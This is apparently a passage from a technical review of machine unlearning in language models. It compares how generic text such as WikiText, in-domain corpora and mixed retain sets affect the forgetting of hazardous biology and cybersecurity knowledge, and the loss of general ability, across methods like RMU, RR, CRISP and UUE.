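| Field removed | Accuracy in the field | Related subject | Accuracy in the related subject | MMLU overall |
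|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 38.8 → 27.0% | Mathematics | 34.6 → 29.2% | 58.6 → 57.1% |
| Law | 56.7 → 27.8% | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 37.0% | 58.6 → 54.5% |
| Economics | 60.2 → 27.3% | Econometrics | 45.6 → 41.2% | 58.6 → 55.0% |

Mathematics started less than 10 points above the 25% expected from guessing, and jurisprudence started 46 points above it. Jurisprudence lost 74% of this margin, mathematics 56% and econometrics 21%. The overall scores include the removed subjects, so part of their fall is intended.

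Forgetting may not require all of these losses. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) report a comparison that suggests virology is partly separable from the knowledge that WMDP targets. Instead of changing Zephyr's weights, they had another language model judge whether each question would suit a general college exam in biology or computer science. If not, they instructed Zephyr to give a random wrong answer.

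| Method | WMDP biology | Virology | WMDP cybersecurity | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7% | 52.4% | 44.0% | 65.0% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 25.9% | 28.2% | 45.0% |
| Filter | 47.5% | 48.2% | 37.4% | 64.0% |

For every point removed from WMDP biology, the virology score fell by 0.26 points with the filter and 0.82 with RMU. In computing, the drops were 0.15 and 1.27 points. But the filter blocked much less than RMU, and a stricter one might have rejected more harmless questions. The filter also leaves all the knowledge in the weights, so it can't replace unlearning, but its results show that a better boundary exists than the one RMU found with WikiText.

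### The same retain text with other methods

RMU's results could reflect the method as much as the retain data. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a wider view in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, although they mainly studied the forget set. They had GPT-4o mini write a synthetic textbook on each target, from elementary to PhD level, and kept its 20,000 longest sentences. They compared these sentences with the WMDP forget text and other alternatives, using WikiText as the retain set in every run.

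They tested three methods, RMU, RR (representation rerouting) and ELM (erasure of language memory), on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. RMU updated layers 5 to 7. RR turns the hidden states for forget text away from their original direction, and ELM trains the model to predict hazardous text as a non-expert would. RR and ELM both train adapters. The tests included GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, and TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions.

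For each combination, Zhu and colleagues tried many settings and averaged the results from the three that best balanced forgetting and general ability. They measured general ability on GSM8K, TriviaQA and a short version of MMLU, so the search favoured settings that preserved scores on those tests. The table gives their results with the WMDP biology forget set.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | College biology | College medicine | GSM8K | TriviaQA |
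|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | None | 67.5% | 59.6% | 72.9% | 57.8% | 50.2% | 56.8% |
| Mistral | RMU | 30.9% | 56.9% | 60.4% | 44.3% | 48.6% | 55.8% |
| Mistral | RR | 28.0% | 59.4% | 69.7% | 56.8% | 48.7% | 59.1% |
| Mistral | ELM | 32.3% | 50.0% | 46.3% | 41.0% | 41.6% | 51.0% |
| Llama-3 | None | 71.0% | 63.8% | 74.3% | 63.0% | 75.3% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3 | RMU | 27.8% | 59.7% | 72.7% | 57.2% | 66.4% | 50.6% |
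| Llama-3 | RR | 29.2% | 53.7% | 57.6% | 43.0% | 71.3% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3 | ELM | 56.7% | 60.9% | 68.8% | 60.1% | 72.3% | 45.3% |

The MMLU scores in the two RMU rows, including college biology and medicine, are probably swapped. The average changes that Zhu and colleagues report for those rows match the scores only if we compare each model's MMLU score with the other model's starting score. Whether or not the scores are swapped, RMU lowered one model's college biology score by at least 12 points and the other's by less than 2.

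RR on Mistral is the best result for generic retain data. The model lost nearly all its measurable hazardous knowledge, but only 3 points in college biology and 1 in college medicine. With the same method and two corpora, Llama-3 lost 17 points in college biology and 20 in college medicine. WikiText was clearly insufficient for Llama-3, so a developer can't assume that a good result on one model will carry over to another.

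Unlearning did less damage to factual knowledge outside biology. TriviaQA scores changed by at most 2.3 points with RMU and RR, and both RR models scored slightly higher than before. With ELM, both models lost about 6 points, even though Llama-3 kept much of its hazardous knowledge. Zhu and colleagues did not report virology scores, which fell sharply in the original WMDP experiments, so these results may understate the damage to knowledge closest to the target.

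### Multi-step reasoning, answer formats and code

WikiText is drawn from Wikipedia, which has few worked problems, dialogues or computer programs. A retain loss on WikiText might therefore not reflect damage to a model's ability to solve problems, hold a conversation or write code, but this is a prediction that needs to be checked by testing those abilities.

The most striking evidence on multi-step reasoning comes from Zhu and colleagues' cybersecurity runs with RR. Other researchers had scraped the CTFTime forget set from the web.

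| Model | Forget text | WMDP cybersecurity | GSM8K | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | WMDP passages | 26.0% | 3.7% | 56.6% | 55.4% |
| Mistral | Synthetic textbook | 23.9% | 47.7% | 58.6% | 57.4% |
| Llama-3 | CTFTime | 24.8% | 6.7% | 54.9% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3 | Synthetic textbook | 25.7% | 75.5% | 51.4% | 63.3% |

All four models had fallen to about chance on the hazardous questions. Two of them had also lost almost all their ability to solve the school math problems in GSM8K, although the search had favored settings with high GSM8K scores. Llama-3's GSM8K score fell from 75.3% to 6.7%, while its MMLU score fell by less than 2 points and its TriviaQA score rose.

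This fits the idea that WikiText protects facts better than reasoning, but the two models may instead have lost the ability to write long answers of any kind. GSM8K requires a long written solution, whereas TriviaQA needs a few words and MMLU a single letter, and the study has no separate test of fluency. The study also does not show that worked problems in the retain data would have helped, since the retain set never changed.

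Both models kept nearly all their GSM8K accuracy with the synthetic textbook, so the choice of forget text made a difference. Non-technical text also lowered accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues used excerpts from the Harry Potter novels as the forget text with RMU, Llama-3's GSM8K score fell to 20.6%, compared with 73.3% when they used a synthetic textbook about the novels.

Dang and colleagues found much smaller changes in mathematics with their variant of RMU, but the models' low starting scores left little room for a drop. Zephyr's GSM8K score went from 15.8% to 15.1%, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 10.1% to 6.8%. The prompts contained no worked examples. With five, the original Qwen model scored 81.8%, so 10.1% is a poor measure of its mathematical ability. Qwen had also forgotten very little, as its WMDP accuracy fell only from 64.4% to 58.8%.

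The evidence on questions and instructions is mixed. RMU lowered MT-Bench scores by 0.23 points in Zephyr, 0.06 in Yi and 0.13 in Mixtral, from starting scores between 7.3 and 8.3, so the models could still hold a conversation. Dang and colleagues found that multiple-choice scores on TruthfulQA moved by less than 1 point and refusals of harmless requests rose by 1 point. A skill can evidently survive unlearning even when the retain data contains no examples of it.

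Two of their other tests show weaknesses. In one, the prompt contained only a country's name and an empty label, and the model had to infer that the answer was the capital. Zephyr's accuracy fell from 24.6% to 11.2% after unlearning. But when they replaced the random vector with one that represented this task, the unlearned model reached 69.0%. It had evidently retained many of the capitals, so the lower score probably reflects a failure to identify the task.

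In the other test, the model had to label sentences as positive or negative. After unlearning with a random vector, Mistral gave neither label for 93.2% of the positive sentences, up from 0% before. In a separate run on negative sentences, it gave neither label for only 0.5%. The model in that run also had a higher MMLU score, so the failure may depend on the training settings.

Code is the least tested of these skills. Unlearning could plausibly damage it, because WikiText should offer it little protection and the WMDP cybersecurity forget set comes from GitHub. This risk is an inference, since none of these experiments gives a separate score for programming. The college computer science and computer security subjects are multiple-choice and don't require the model to write a program. MT-Bench has some coding prompts, but Li and colleagues report only its overall score.

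### The case for generic text

Generic text takes little work to prepare. Zhu and colleagues used WikiText unchanged for biosecurity, cybersecurity and Harry Potter, while a subject-specific corpus needs new searches and exclusions for each target. WikiText is also familiar to most models. *PreUnlearn* found that the models it tested already predicted WikiText passages well, so they would learn little new from next-token training on them.

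The claim that generic text is unlikely to restore the target is plausible but has less support. With WikiText as retain data, RMU still brought WMDP accuracy close to chance, as did RR in the runs above. These results show that forgetting is possible with generic text, but not that it works better than with text from the same field. Li and colleagues describe the only direct comparison, but give no numbers.

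Broad retain data may also weaken forgetting. *CLUE* (2025) used MMLU questions as a general retain set for WMDP cybersecurity and compared them with sets drawn from one to ten specific tasks. Forgetting was stronger with the specific tasks than with MMLU, but it weakened as more tasks were added. Utility rose with each increase and matched the MMLU result at seven tasks. MMLU is a poor substitute for WikiText here, though, because it includes computer security questions, which may have preserved some of the knowledge the model was meant to forget.

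The last argument is that generic text works well enough with methods that edit only a few layers. Results from RMU's early competitors seem to support this. Li and colleagues gave SCRUB the same forget and retain text as RMU. SCRUB alternately pushes a model's predictions away from the original model's on forget text and pulls them back on retain text. Zephyr's MMLU score fell to 51.2% and its MT-Bench score fell from 7.33 to 1.43, yet it still answered 43.8% of the hazardous biology questions correctly. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) also reports difficulty using WikiText and the WMDP corpora with methods other than RMU, especially for biology, and its experiments ended up using a mixture of WikiText and questions.

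But the number of edited layers does not explain all the results. RR's adapters cover many more layers than RMU's updates, yet RR on Mistral kept more general knowledge than RMU did in the original WMDP experiments. When Ling and colleagues applied RMU to Qwen3-8B, a newer model, with WikiText as the retain data, it reduced MMLU accuracy more than it had on Zephyr. None of these studies ran an experiment that varied only the number of layers, which would settle how much this matters.

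## Retain data from the same domain as the target

General text gives the retain loss few examples of the knowledge closest to the target, which is where RMU did most of its damage. Harmless text from the same field could supply those examples. But it is also the most likely to contain the target or depend on it, so whoever builds the corpus has to decide in advance where the domain ends.

### Building and filtering a corpus

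Li, Pan and colleagues drew that boundary in two ways for WMDP. In biology, they filtered forget papers and keyword matches out of the retain set. In cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for chosen topics. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) gives search phrases such as "firewall bypass" and "network sniffing" for the forget set, and "data structures" and "databases" for the retain set.

Keyword exclusion leaves a paper in the retain data if it describes a hazardous method without using any of the listed terms. It also removes harmless papers that contain a listed term. Ashuach and colleagues contrast knowledge of how to make a virus more transmissible with knowledge of how the immune system responds to viral infection. A paper on the immune response will probably mention infection and transmission, so a filter broad enough to catch papers on making viruses more transmissible may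 well discard it too.

A retain set built by inclusion covers only the topics someone thought to search for. WMDP's cybersecurity retain set draws on six topics, none of which is security itself. Harmless subjects close to the target, such as password storage and software patching, therefore appear only if a passage on databases or operating systems happens to cover them.

To see how the two errors combine, suppose a field has 100,000 papers and a developer trains on 5,000 of those that pass a keyword filter.

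| Kind of paper | Before the filter | Removed | Left | Expected among the 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains target knowledge | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 5 |
| Harmless, about viruses | 4,000 | 2,400 | 1,600 | 83 |
| Rest of biology | 95,000 | 0 | 95,000 | 4,912 |

The filter catches 90% of the target papers, but about five still reach the training data. Without the filter, the sample would have about 200 harmless papers on viruses instead of 83. Those 83 papers make up less than 2% of the average in the retain loss, so the model could get much worse at virology without raising the loss much. A longer keyword list would let fewer target papers through, but it would also remove more of the harmless papers on viruses.

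The filter also removes harmless uses of the target's vocabulary. Dang and colleagues argue that unlearning turns forget terms into triggers that disrupt the model's answers to harmless questions. If they are right, the discarded papers include some of the most useful text for the retain loss.

### Recovering neighbours from the model

*From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses no corpus and instead prompts the model for information closely related to the target. On RWKU, a benchmark about famous people, its method, MAGE, starts from a person's name.

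1. Ask the model about the target ten times and extract the entities from each answer, such as people, works and places. Keep those that appear in at least 20% of the answers.
2. Ask about the target again together with each entity kept, and add the new entities that pass the same threshold.
3. Join the entities in a graph. The weight of a link is the share of mentions that go to that entity.
4. Take 200 random walks through the graph and discard those with weak links.
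5. Have the model write a short statement about each pair of adjacent entities on a walk, and turn it into a question.

The weight of the link from entity u to entity v is

$$w(u,v) = \frac{c(u,v)}{\sum_{v'} c(u,v')}$$

where c(u,v) counts how often v comes up in answers about u. If three entities come up 6, 3 and 1 times, their links have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. To spread the walks out, MAGE divides each weight by one plus the number of earlier visits. After two visits to the first entity, its weight counts as 0.2, and the second becomes the likelier next step.

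The answer to a forget question is the target, such as Taylor Swift for the question of who released "Blank Space" in 2014. For the neighbour set, the walks start from an entity strongly linked to the target and never pass through the target. Ed Sheeran is the answer to one of the resulting questions.

This procedure adapts to the model because it finds the links that the model makes. It took an average of 88 rounds per person on RWKU, with up to ten queries in each. It can also make both of the errors that a keyword filter makes. When Li, Zhang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B about Taylor Swift, one of the close neighbours was "Taylor Alison Swift". A rule that looked only for the exact name would treat the target's full name as a different person to retain.

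MAGE does not check whether the questions are true. Li, Zhang and colleagues varied the share of correct forget questions from 0% to 100%, and the results hardly changed. They did not repeat the test for the neighbour set, where errors could matter more. If that set contained a wrong answer about Ed Sheeran, a next-token retain loss would teach it to the model, whereas a KL loss would only hold the model to its original predictions.

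### Neighbours compared with Wikipedia

Li, Zhang and colleagues then replaced the neighbour set with Wikipedia data and kept the same forget set. They used Llama-2-7b-chat and averaged the scores over eight famous people. The scores measure how much of the correct answer's wording the model reproduces.

| Method | Retain data | Forget score (lower is better) | Neighbour score (higher is better) |
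|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | – | 0.6779 | 0.6895 |
| Gradient difference | Wikipedia | 0.4834 | 0.5644 |
| Gradient difference | Neighbour set | 0.4861 | 0.5835 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | Wikipedia | 0.5353 | 0.6030 |
| Gradient ascent with KL | Neighbour set | 0.5407 | 0.6157 |

With both methods, the neighbour set prevented about 15% of the damage to neighbouring knowledge. The models trained on it also forgot slightly less, but that doesn't explain the whole gap. With gradient difference, the neighbour score fell by 0.55 points per point of forgetting when the neighbour set was the retain data, and by 0.64 when Wikipedia was. With the KL loss, the corresponding drops were 0.54 and 0.61.

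The differences are small and have no error bars, so noise could explain much of them. The paper describes the replacement as "the Wiki data used by the baseline", which could mean general articles or pages about related people. If it means pages about related people, the experiment compared two kinds of neighbour data.

Another result from the same paper casts doubt on how much the neighbour set protects. Gradient ascent with no retain data reached a forget score of 0.5366 and a neighbour score of 0.6382, both better than the KL run with neighbours. The gradient ascent run also used a higher learning rate and one more epoch, so retain data was not the only difference. Still, if the neighbour set protected neighbours well, the run that used it should have clearly beaten the run with no retain data.

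Unlearning also damaged knowledge less closely related to the forget set. With gradient difference and the neighbour set as retain data, MMLU accuracy fell by less than 1 point, but the score on TriviaQA's short factual questions fell from 40.6% to 24.7%. The comparison with Wikipedia covers only forget and neighbour scores, so it doesn't show whether general text would have prevented the drop on TriviaQA.

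It is also unclear how the result would transfer to a domain. A famous person's neighbours are mostly other people, who can be told apart from the target by name. If a developer asked a model about virology, the answers would list techniques and diseases that occur in both harmless and hazardous work, and keeping the word "virology" out of the questions would not separate the harmless work from the hazardous.

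### Turning papers into questions

For the WMDP domains, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tentatively attributes the difficulty of using the raw corpora and WikiText to the many differences between these texts besides subject. For example, a scientific paper has citations and section headings that an encyclopedia article lacks. A model could reach a low loss by disrupting only text that looks like a paper, and still answer a hazardous question written in exam format.

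To remove such differences, the researchers had Google's Gemini Flash write questions and answers from passages in all four WMDP corpora (the forget and retain sets for biology and cybersecurity). After trying various combinations, they used forget questions as the forget set and an equal mix of in-domain questions and WikiText as the retain data for the final experiments on Gemma-2-2B.

Because the forget and retain sets now both contained questions, the question format no longer identified the target. Peleg and colleagues paired forget and retain questions of the same form for SUITE for the same reason. But the conversion also made the forget set more like the WMDP test, which could improve forgetting regardless of the retain data. The paper gives no scores for the other mixes, so the final choice is evidence of what worked for its researchers, but not of how much each half contributed.

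Li, Pan and colleagues had earlier found that RMU performed worse with retain text from the same field as the target, which they attributed to relearning. But their retain text came from raw papers and GitHub passages, so differences in format may also have contributed, and in-domain questions might have worked better.

### CRISP: in-domain text as a contrast

Ashuach and colleagues use the in-domain corpus both as retain data and to locate the target inside the model. Their method, CRISP, relies on sparse autoencoders, small networks that represent a hidden state as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable topic.

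CRISP runs the forget and retain texts through the model and records which features become active. For each feature i, it computes

$$\Delta_i = \phi_i(D_f) - \phi_i(D_r), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{A_i(D_f)}{A_i(D_r) + \epsilon}$$

where φ counts the tokens on which the feature is active, A adds up the strength of its activity, and ε is a small constant. It takes the features with the largest Δ and keeps those whose ρ exceeds a threshold. Training then lowers their activity on forget text, while a hidden-state loss holds the model steady on retain text. A third loss does the same for 20 sentences per domain that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote, to keep the model's writing coherent.

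The choice of retain corpus affects which features CRISP suppresses. As an invented example, suppose a feature for cells in general is active on 900 tokens of hazardous papers and 850 tokens of ordinary biology. Its Δ is only 50, so CRISP would probably not suppress it. If the retain corpus were WikiText and the feature were active on 10 tokens there, Δ would be 890 and CRISP might suppress it. CRISP can't identify which parts of biology are harmless from generic text.

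Ashuach and colleagues sampled 5,000 entries from each of the two biology corpora and used all 986 cybersecurity entries, cutting each entry to 1,000 characters. They tried 200 settings per method. The next table gives the biology results. "Ordinary biology" is accuracy on MMLU's high school and college biology questions, and fluency scores range from 0 to 2.

| Model | Method | WMDP biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency |
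|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 68.3% | 76.8% | 61.2% | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ELM | 41.4% | 62.2% | 55.3% | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 59.5% | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 60.3% | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 55.3% | 55.3% | 46.3% | 1.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ELM | 27.8% | 40.5% | 35.8% | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 0.76 |
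| Gemma-2-2B | CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 46.3% | 0.92 |

CRISP preserved nearly all of both models' ordinary biology knowledge and still removed most of the hazardous knowledge that the test can detect. With ELM and RMU, which apparently used the same retain corpus, the models lost 6 to 15 points in ordinary biology. In-domain text alone therefore doesn't preserve a model's knowledge of a field, and the choice of method made a larger difference here than the choice of corpus did for Li, Zhang and colleagues.

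The cybersecurity results are less informative because the two models started at only 54% and 39% accuracy on high school and college computer science. CRISP lowered each model's accuracy by 1 point, probably a single question.

Ashuach and colleagues report virology and computer security, the subjects that RMU damaged most with WikiText as retain data, only as part of the overall MMLU score. The fluency scores are a closer test of these subjects, because the prompts cover topics such as infection, genetics, malware and encryption. Llama's fluency in biology fell by more than a third even with CRISP. In one example, the RMU model was given the opening of a harmless sentence about viruses needing host cells and produced a meaningless string of words. A retain corpus with most virology filtered out would do little to preserve the model's ability to complete such a sentence, although Ashuach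 and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The features most active on both of the two biology corpora mainly represented formatting and text structure, which suggests that the corpora separate the subjects fairly well. But two of the features that CRISP selected for suppression in Gemma were labeled as representing flowers and financial crises. The first also responded to text about viral replication, and the second to text about poisoning and terrorism. Suppressing them could affect writing on gardening or banking, which a biology corpus would not protect.

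### Retain text as a fixed constraint

The earlier example with three weights suggested that wide enough coverage can make forgetting impossible. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases its method, UUE, on the same geometry, so it shows how in-domain text would affect the space left for forgetting.

UUE inserts a matrix U after the feed-forward part of selected layers. U starts as the identity, which changes nothing. The method collects the hidden states for retain text as the columns of a matrix $H_R$ and finds the eigenvectors of $H_R H_R^\top$. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue is a direction that retain text uses heavily. Those with eigenvalues below a threshold γ are nearly unused, and the matrix N projects onto them. UUE then chooses the change E that minimises

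$$\|(U + E)H_F + A_F\|^2 + \lambda \|E\|^2 \quad \text{subject to } E = EN$$

where $H_F$ contains the hidden states for forget text and $A_F$ contains versions of them that make the original answers more likely. The objective pulls the forget states towards the opposite of $A_F$. Because E acts only along the nearly unused directions, its effect on retain text is limited:

$$\|E H_R\| \le \sqrt{\gamma}\, \|E\|$$

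The constraint also limits forgetting. Suppose hidden states have two dimensions and the retain text produces the states (3, 0) and (0, 0.05). The eigenvalues are 9 and 0.0025, so with γ = 0.01 the second direction is free. A forget state of (2, 1) has 20% of its squared length in that direction, and UUE can change only this part. If the developer adds an in-domain passage with the state (0, 1), the second eigenvalue rises to about 1. This leaves no free direction, so UUE can't change the forget state.

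Before unlearning, a developer could measure how much each retain corpus conflicts with the target by calculating the free share of the forget states for WikiText, general biology and a mixture of the two.

Wang, Liu and colleagues varied γ when they removed 1% of TOFU from Phi-1.5B. Lowering γ from 0.01 to 0.001 left fewer free directions, and overlap with the forget answers rose from 0.318 to 0.332, so forgetting became slightly weaker. Raising it to 0.1 hardly improved forgetting and lowered utility from 0.520 to 0.504.

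One paper defines the retain set as a combination of neighbouring data and general text. For TOFU, it used questions about the remaining authors together with WikiText. After unlearning 5% of the authors, Phi-1.5B's overlap with the forget answers fell from 0.930 to 0.397, while its overlap with the retain answers fell only from 0.929 to 0.912. Forget quality was still far below the usual threshold for success.

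To test coverage, they reduced the number of WikiText samples. Utility dropped only when few samples remained, and forgetting barely changed. They didn't remove the neighbours, so the experiment doesn't show what that half of the mixture contributed.

In the WMDP experiment, UUE used only WikiText as retain data, although its definition of neighbouring data mentions harmless academic texts. On Zephyr-7B, UUE reduced WMDP biology accuracy from 64.5% to 37.0% and cybersecurity accuracy from 44.5% to 33.8%. MMLU accuracy, measured with a focus on topics similar to the two domains, fell from 60.8% to 48.7%. A projection can protect only the directions identified from its retain text, so using WikiText would be expected to reduce accuracy in nearby subjects.

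### Can in-domain text preserve or re-teach the target?

The main objection to in-domain retain data is that it may preserve the target knowledge, in two ways. Harmless text may keep intact the hidden states or weights that the target knowledge also uses. The retain text may also state some of the target knowledge, because the filter missed it or because the same fact belongs in both the retain and forget sets.

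Gradient difference makes the second effect easy to calculate. Suppose a fact appears in $m_f$ of $n_f$ forget passages and $m_r$ of $n_r$ retain passages, and every statement of it has the same gradient g. Each training step then lowers the fact's probability in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{m_f}{n_f} - \alpha\,\frac{m_r}{n_r}\right) g$$

With 5,000 forget passages, 5,000 retain passages and α = 1, the gradients for a fact that appears in 10 forget papers and 10 retain papers cancel, so the model's recall of it doesn't change. If the fact appears in 12 retain papers instead, training reinforces it. Real gradients depend on wording, so the cancellation would be less exact. NPO also gives a forget passage less weight as the passage becomes improbable, so the retain data has more influence later in training. On a shared passage, KL and hidden-state losses pull the model back towards the original,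 which could recall the fact, even though these losses don't reward correct answers.

Whether a model should keep a fact that appears in both the forget and retain data depends on the reason for unlearning. If a publisher wants an article removed, the model should lose the article's wording but can keep information about an event that other sources also report. If the fact itself is dangerous, any paper that states it should have been filtered out of the retain data.

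Some cases are harder to assign. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* gives an example of a question, written for the cybersecurity forget set, about how randomising a program's memory addresses makes an attack harder. This is a standard defence, and a text on operating systems, one of the topics in WMDP's retain corpus, could easily explain it. The same knowledge would then appear in both sets, and the balance between the forget and retain losses would determine whether the model keeps it.

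The few available measurements suggest that same-domain retain data does reduce forgetting, but that the effect can be small. In the comparison by Li, Zhang and colleagues, replacing Wikipedia with neighbours reduced forgetting by about 1% with gradient difference and 4% with the KL loss. Ashuach and colleagues brought WMDP biology accuracy close to chance with general biology as retain data, so same-field text did not block forgetting there.

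Ko and colleagues' experiment on knowledge holes is more worrying. After they fine-tuned an unlearned model on harmless questions alone, it gave harmful answers again. It gave no harmful answers when they included such questions in the retain data and trained on them alongside the forget loss. The danger may be greatest when training on harmless text continues after forgetting has stopped. Their forget set had only 50 examples, so this is still a hypothesis for forget sets that cover whole domains.

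A relearning attack that used only the harmless in-domain corpus would show how much of the target that corpus can bring back. The relearning attacks on WMDP don't measure this because they also trained on forget text. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* used seven attack configurations, and every data mix in them contained forget text. Dang and colleagues also retrained their models on forget samples.

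### In-domain, generic and mixed corpora

Results across papers show no clear advantage for in-domain text. After RMU with WikiText as the retain data, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B each lost about 5 points in college biology. With general biology text instead, Llama-3.1-8B lost 9 points and Gemma-2-2B lost 6.5, on a test that also included high school questions. The models and settings differ too much for this to show that in-domain text does harm. But if in-domain text gave strong protection regardless of the method, some benefit should be visible in these scores.

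The argument for mixing retain corpora is that each one leaves different gaps. Models unlearned with WikiText as the retain set lost knowledge of virology and computer security, while Llama-2 lost much of its general factual knowledge with a neighbour set. Two research groups independently chose mixtures, but neither published a comparison of its mixture with the individual corpora.

There is weak evidence that, for famous people, retaining neighbours protects nearby knowledge slightly better than retaining Wikipedia text. For whole domains, Li, Pan and colleagues mention the only direct comparison, which favoured generic text, but they don't report scores. None of these studies published a test on WMDP that changed only the retain corpus and compared generic, in-domain and mixed text at the same level of forgetting. Such a test would also need separate scores for virology and computer security,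 because in-domain text has the most potential to help in those subjects.

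## How much retain data to use, and how to choose and mix it

A developer who has settled on a retain corpus still has to decide how much of it to use, and "more retain data" can refer to any of four quantities:

- the number of distinct retain examples
- the number of times each example appears in training
- the number of retain examples shown for each forget example
- the weight α on the retain loss

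Arithmetic ties the first three together. If training shows r retain examples for each forget example, one pass over $N_f$ forget examples takes the model through $N_r$ retain examples

$$\frac{r N_f}{N_r}$$

times. With 10,000 forget examples, 500 retain examples and one-to-one pairing, that is 20 passes, so after five epochs the model has seen each retain example 100 times. At the other extreme, a pass over the forget set in TOFU's smallest task covers only about 1% of the retain set.

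The ratio of retain to forget examples is easy to confuse with the retain weight α. If the code averages each loss over its batch, using four retain examples per forget example instead of one roughly halves the random error in the retain gradient but doesn't strengthen the retain loss. Doubling α doubles the retain gradient whatever the batch contains. If the code sums the losses instead, a larger ratio does act like a larger weight.

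Repeating retain examples is riskiest with next-token training. A model that sees the same 500 answers 20 times per epoch can memorize them, and the retain loss then stays low even if its other answers are getting worse. KL and hidden-state losses don't train the model to reproduce the answers, but it can still match the original model on those 500 examples while drifting from it on others.

### From 500 examples to 25

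Ling and colleagues varied only the number of distinct retain examples, keeping the total number of presentations the same. They used nested subsets of 500 WikiText examples with RA², a method that moves the hidden states of forget text towards those of retain text. Their default run on Zephyr-7B has 250 updates with four retain examples each, so each example would appear about twice in a run with all 500 and about 40 times in a run with 25.

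| Distinct examples | MMLU | Swapped option | WMDP item first | Biosecurity label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 56.56% | 56.67% | 41.77% | 56.25% |
| 250 | 52.85% | 53.21% | 44.19% | 48.44% |
| 100 | 55.90% | 58.28% | 52.04% | 53.12% |
| 50 | 54.90% | 57.41% | 50.11% | 50.00% |
| 25 | 56.03% | 58.11% | 51.82% | 48.44% |

MMLU accuracy was only half a point lower with a twentieth of the text. The largest drop came at 250 examples, and lack of coverage can't explain it, because those 250 include the 100 examples that did better. The forget-adjacent scores also show no clear trend. The label scores are all multiples of 1/64, which suggests the test had 64 questions. The fall from 56.25% to 48.44% would then be a difference of five questions.

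Accuracy after a WMDP item rose by about 10 points with the three smallest subsets, but those models may have forgotten less rather than benefited from using less data. When Ling and colleagues weakened the forget loss by a third in another experiment, accuracy after a WMDP item was 53.9%, while average accuracy on the hazardous questions was still 49.7%. They report no forget scores for the test of data amounts, so its results can't rule out weaker forgetting.

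Twenty-five examples may not be enough in general. RA²'s retain loss compares hidden states at every token, so each example supplies many comparisons. The method collected 5,268 token states from its first seven or eight batches of four, which implies fewer than 200 tokens per example and somewhat under 5,000 in 25 examples. A next-token loss on 25 short answers would cover far fewer tokens. The default run is also short and changes only one weight matrix in each of four layers, so it can do less damage than updating the whole model.

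The experiment also measures redundancy within a single corpus. In the example with three weights, a retain vector adds protection only if it isn't a linear combination of the others. If 25 passages of WikiText cover nearly the same directions as 500, removing the other 475 changes little. The experiment doesn't show what happens to a direction missing from all 500, such as one used for virology or for long mathematical solutions, and it has no separate scores for those skills.

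### The weight on the retain loss

The same method was much more sensitive to the retain weight. Ling and colleagues tried two values below their default of 260.

| Retain weight | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU | WMDP item first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.0% | 24.6% | 26.8% | 26.9% |
| 80 | 27.3% | 28.0% | 55.3% | 29.3% |
| 260 | 29.3% | 27.3% | 56.6% | 43.0% |

Without the retain loss, the model fell to about chance on everything. A weight of 80 restored almost all of its MMLU accuracy but hardly any of its accuracy on questions that follow a WMDP item. A developer who lowered the weight until MMLU accuracy began to drop would therefore lower it too far. The table includes no weight above 260, so the default may not be the best value.

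The ratio of the retain weight to the forget weight is probably what matters. AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, scales its steps by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying both losses by the same constant changes very little. RA²'s default forget weight on Zephyr is 0.01, which gives a ratio of 26,000. Raising the forget weight by a third reduces the ratio to about 19,500, and this lowered accuracy after a WMDP item to 32.6%. Setting the retain weight to 80 instead gives a ratio of 8,000, and that accuracy is 29.3%. Both experiments therefore fit the same pattern: as the ratio decreases, accuracy near the target falls quickly, while MMLU falls by less than 2 points.

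These numbers don't carry over to other models. On Qwen3-8B, Ling and colleagues used a retain weight of 20 and a forget weight of 15, a relative weight of only 1.3. The sizes of the two losses depend on the model and the layer, so a published weight is at most a starting point for a search.

A fixed weight also doesn't stop damage from building up. In a further test, the researchers randomly divided the WMDP biology forget set into four parts and unlearned them in turn, with 150 updates for each part and retain data in every update. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 54.6% after the first part to 31.6%, 29.7% and 27.4% after the next three, while MMLU accuracy fell from 57.4% to 55.6%, 54.3% and 53.3%. The last two stages lowered hazardous accuracy by only about 4 points and MMLU accuracy by about 2.

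### One-to-one, cyclic and modular schedules

When there are more retain examples than forget examples, a developer can leave some retain data out of each epoch or repeat the forget data. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* compares four schedules on 20 little-known people from Wikipedia. Its dataset has 98 forget questions and 1,801 retain questions, and each training pair contains one of each.

| Schedule | How it forms pairs | Pairs per epoch |
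|---|---|---|
| One-to-one, fixed | The same 98 retain questions every epoch | 98 |
| One-to-one, random | A new random 98 each epoch | 98 |
| Cyclic | All retain questions, with the forget questions repeating in order | 1,801 |
| Modular | All retain questions, each with a forget question about the same person | 1,801 |

General-knowledge questions belong to no target, so the modular schedule gives each of them a random forget question.

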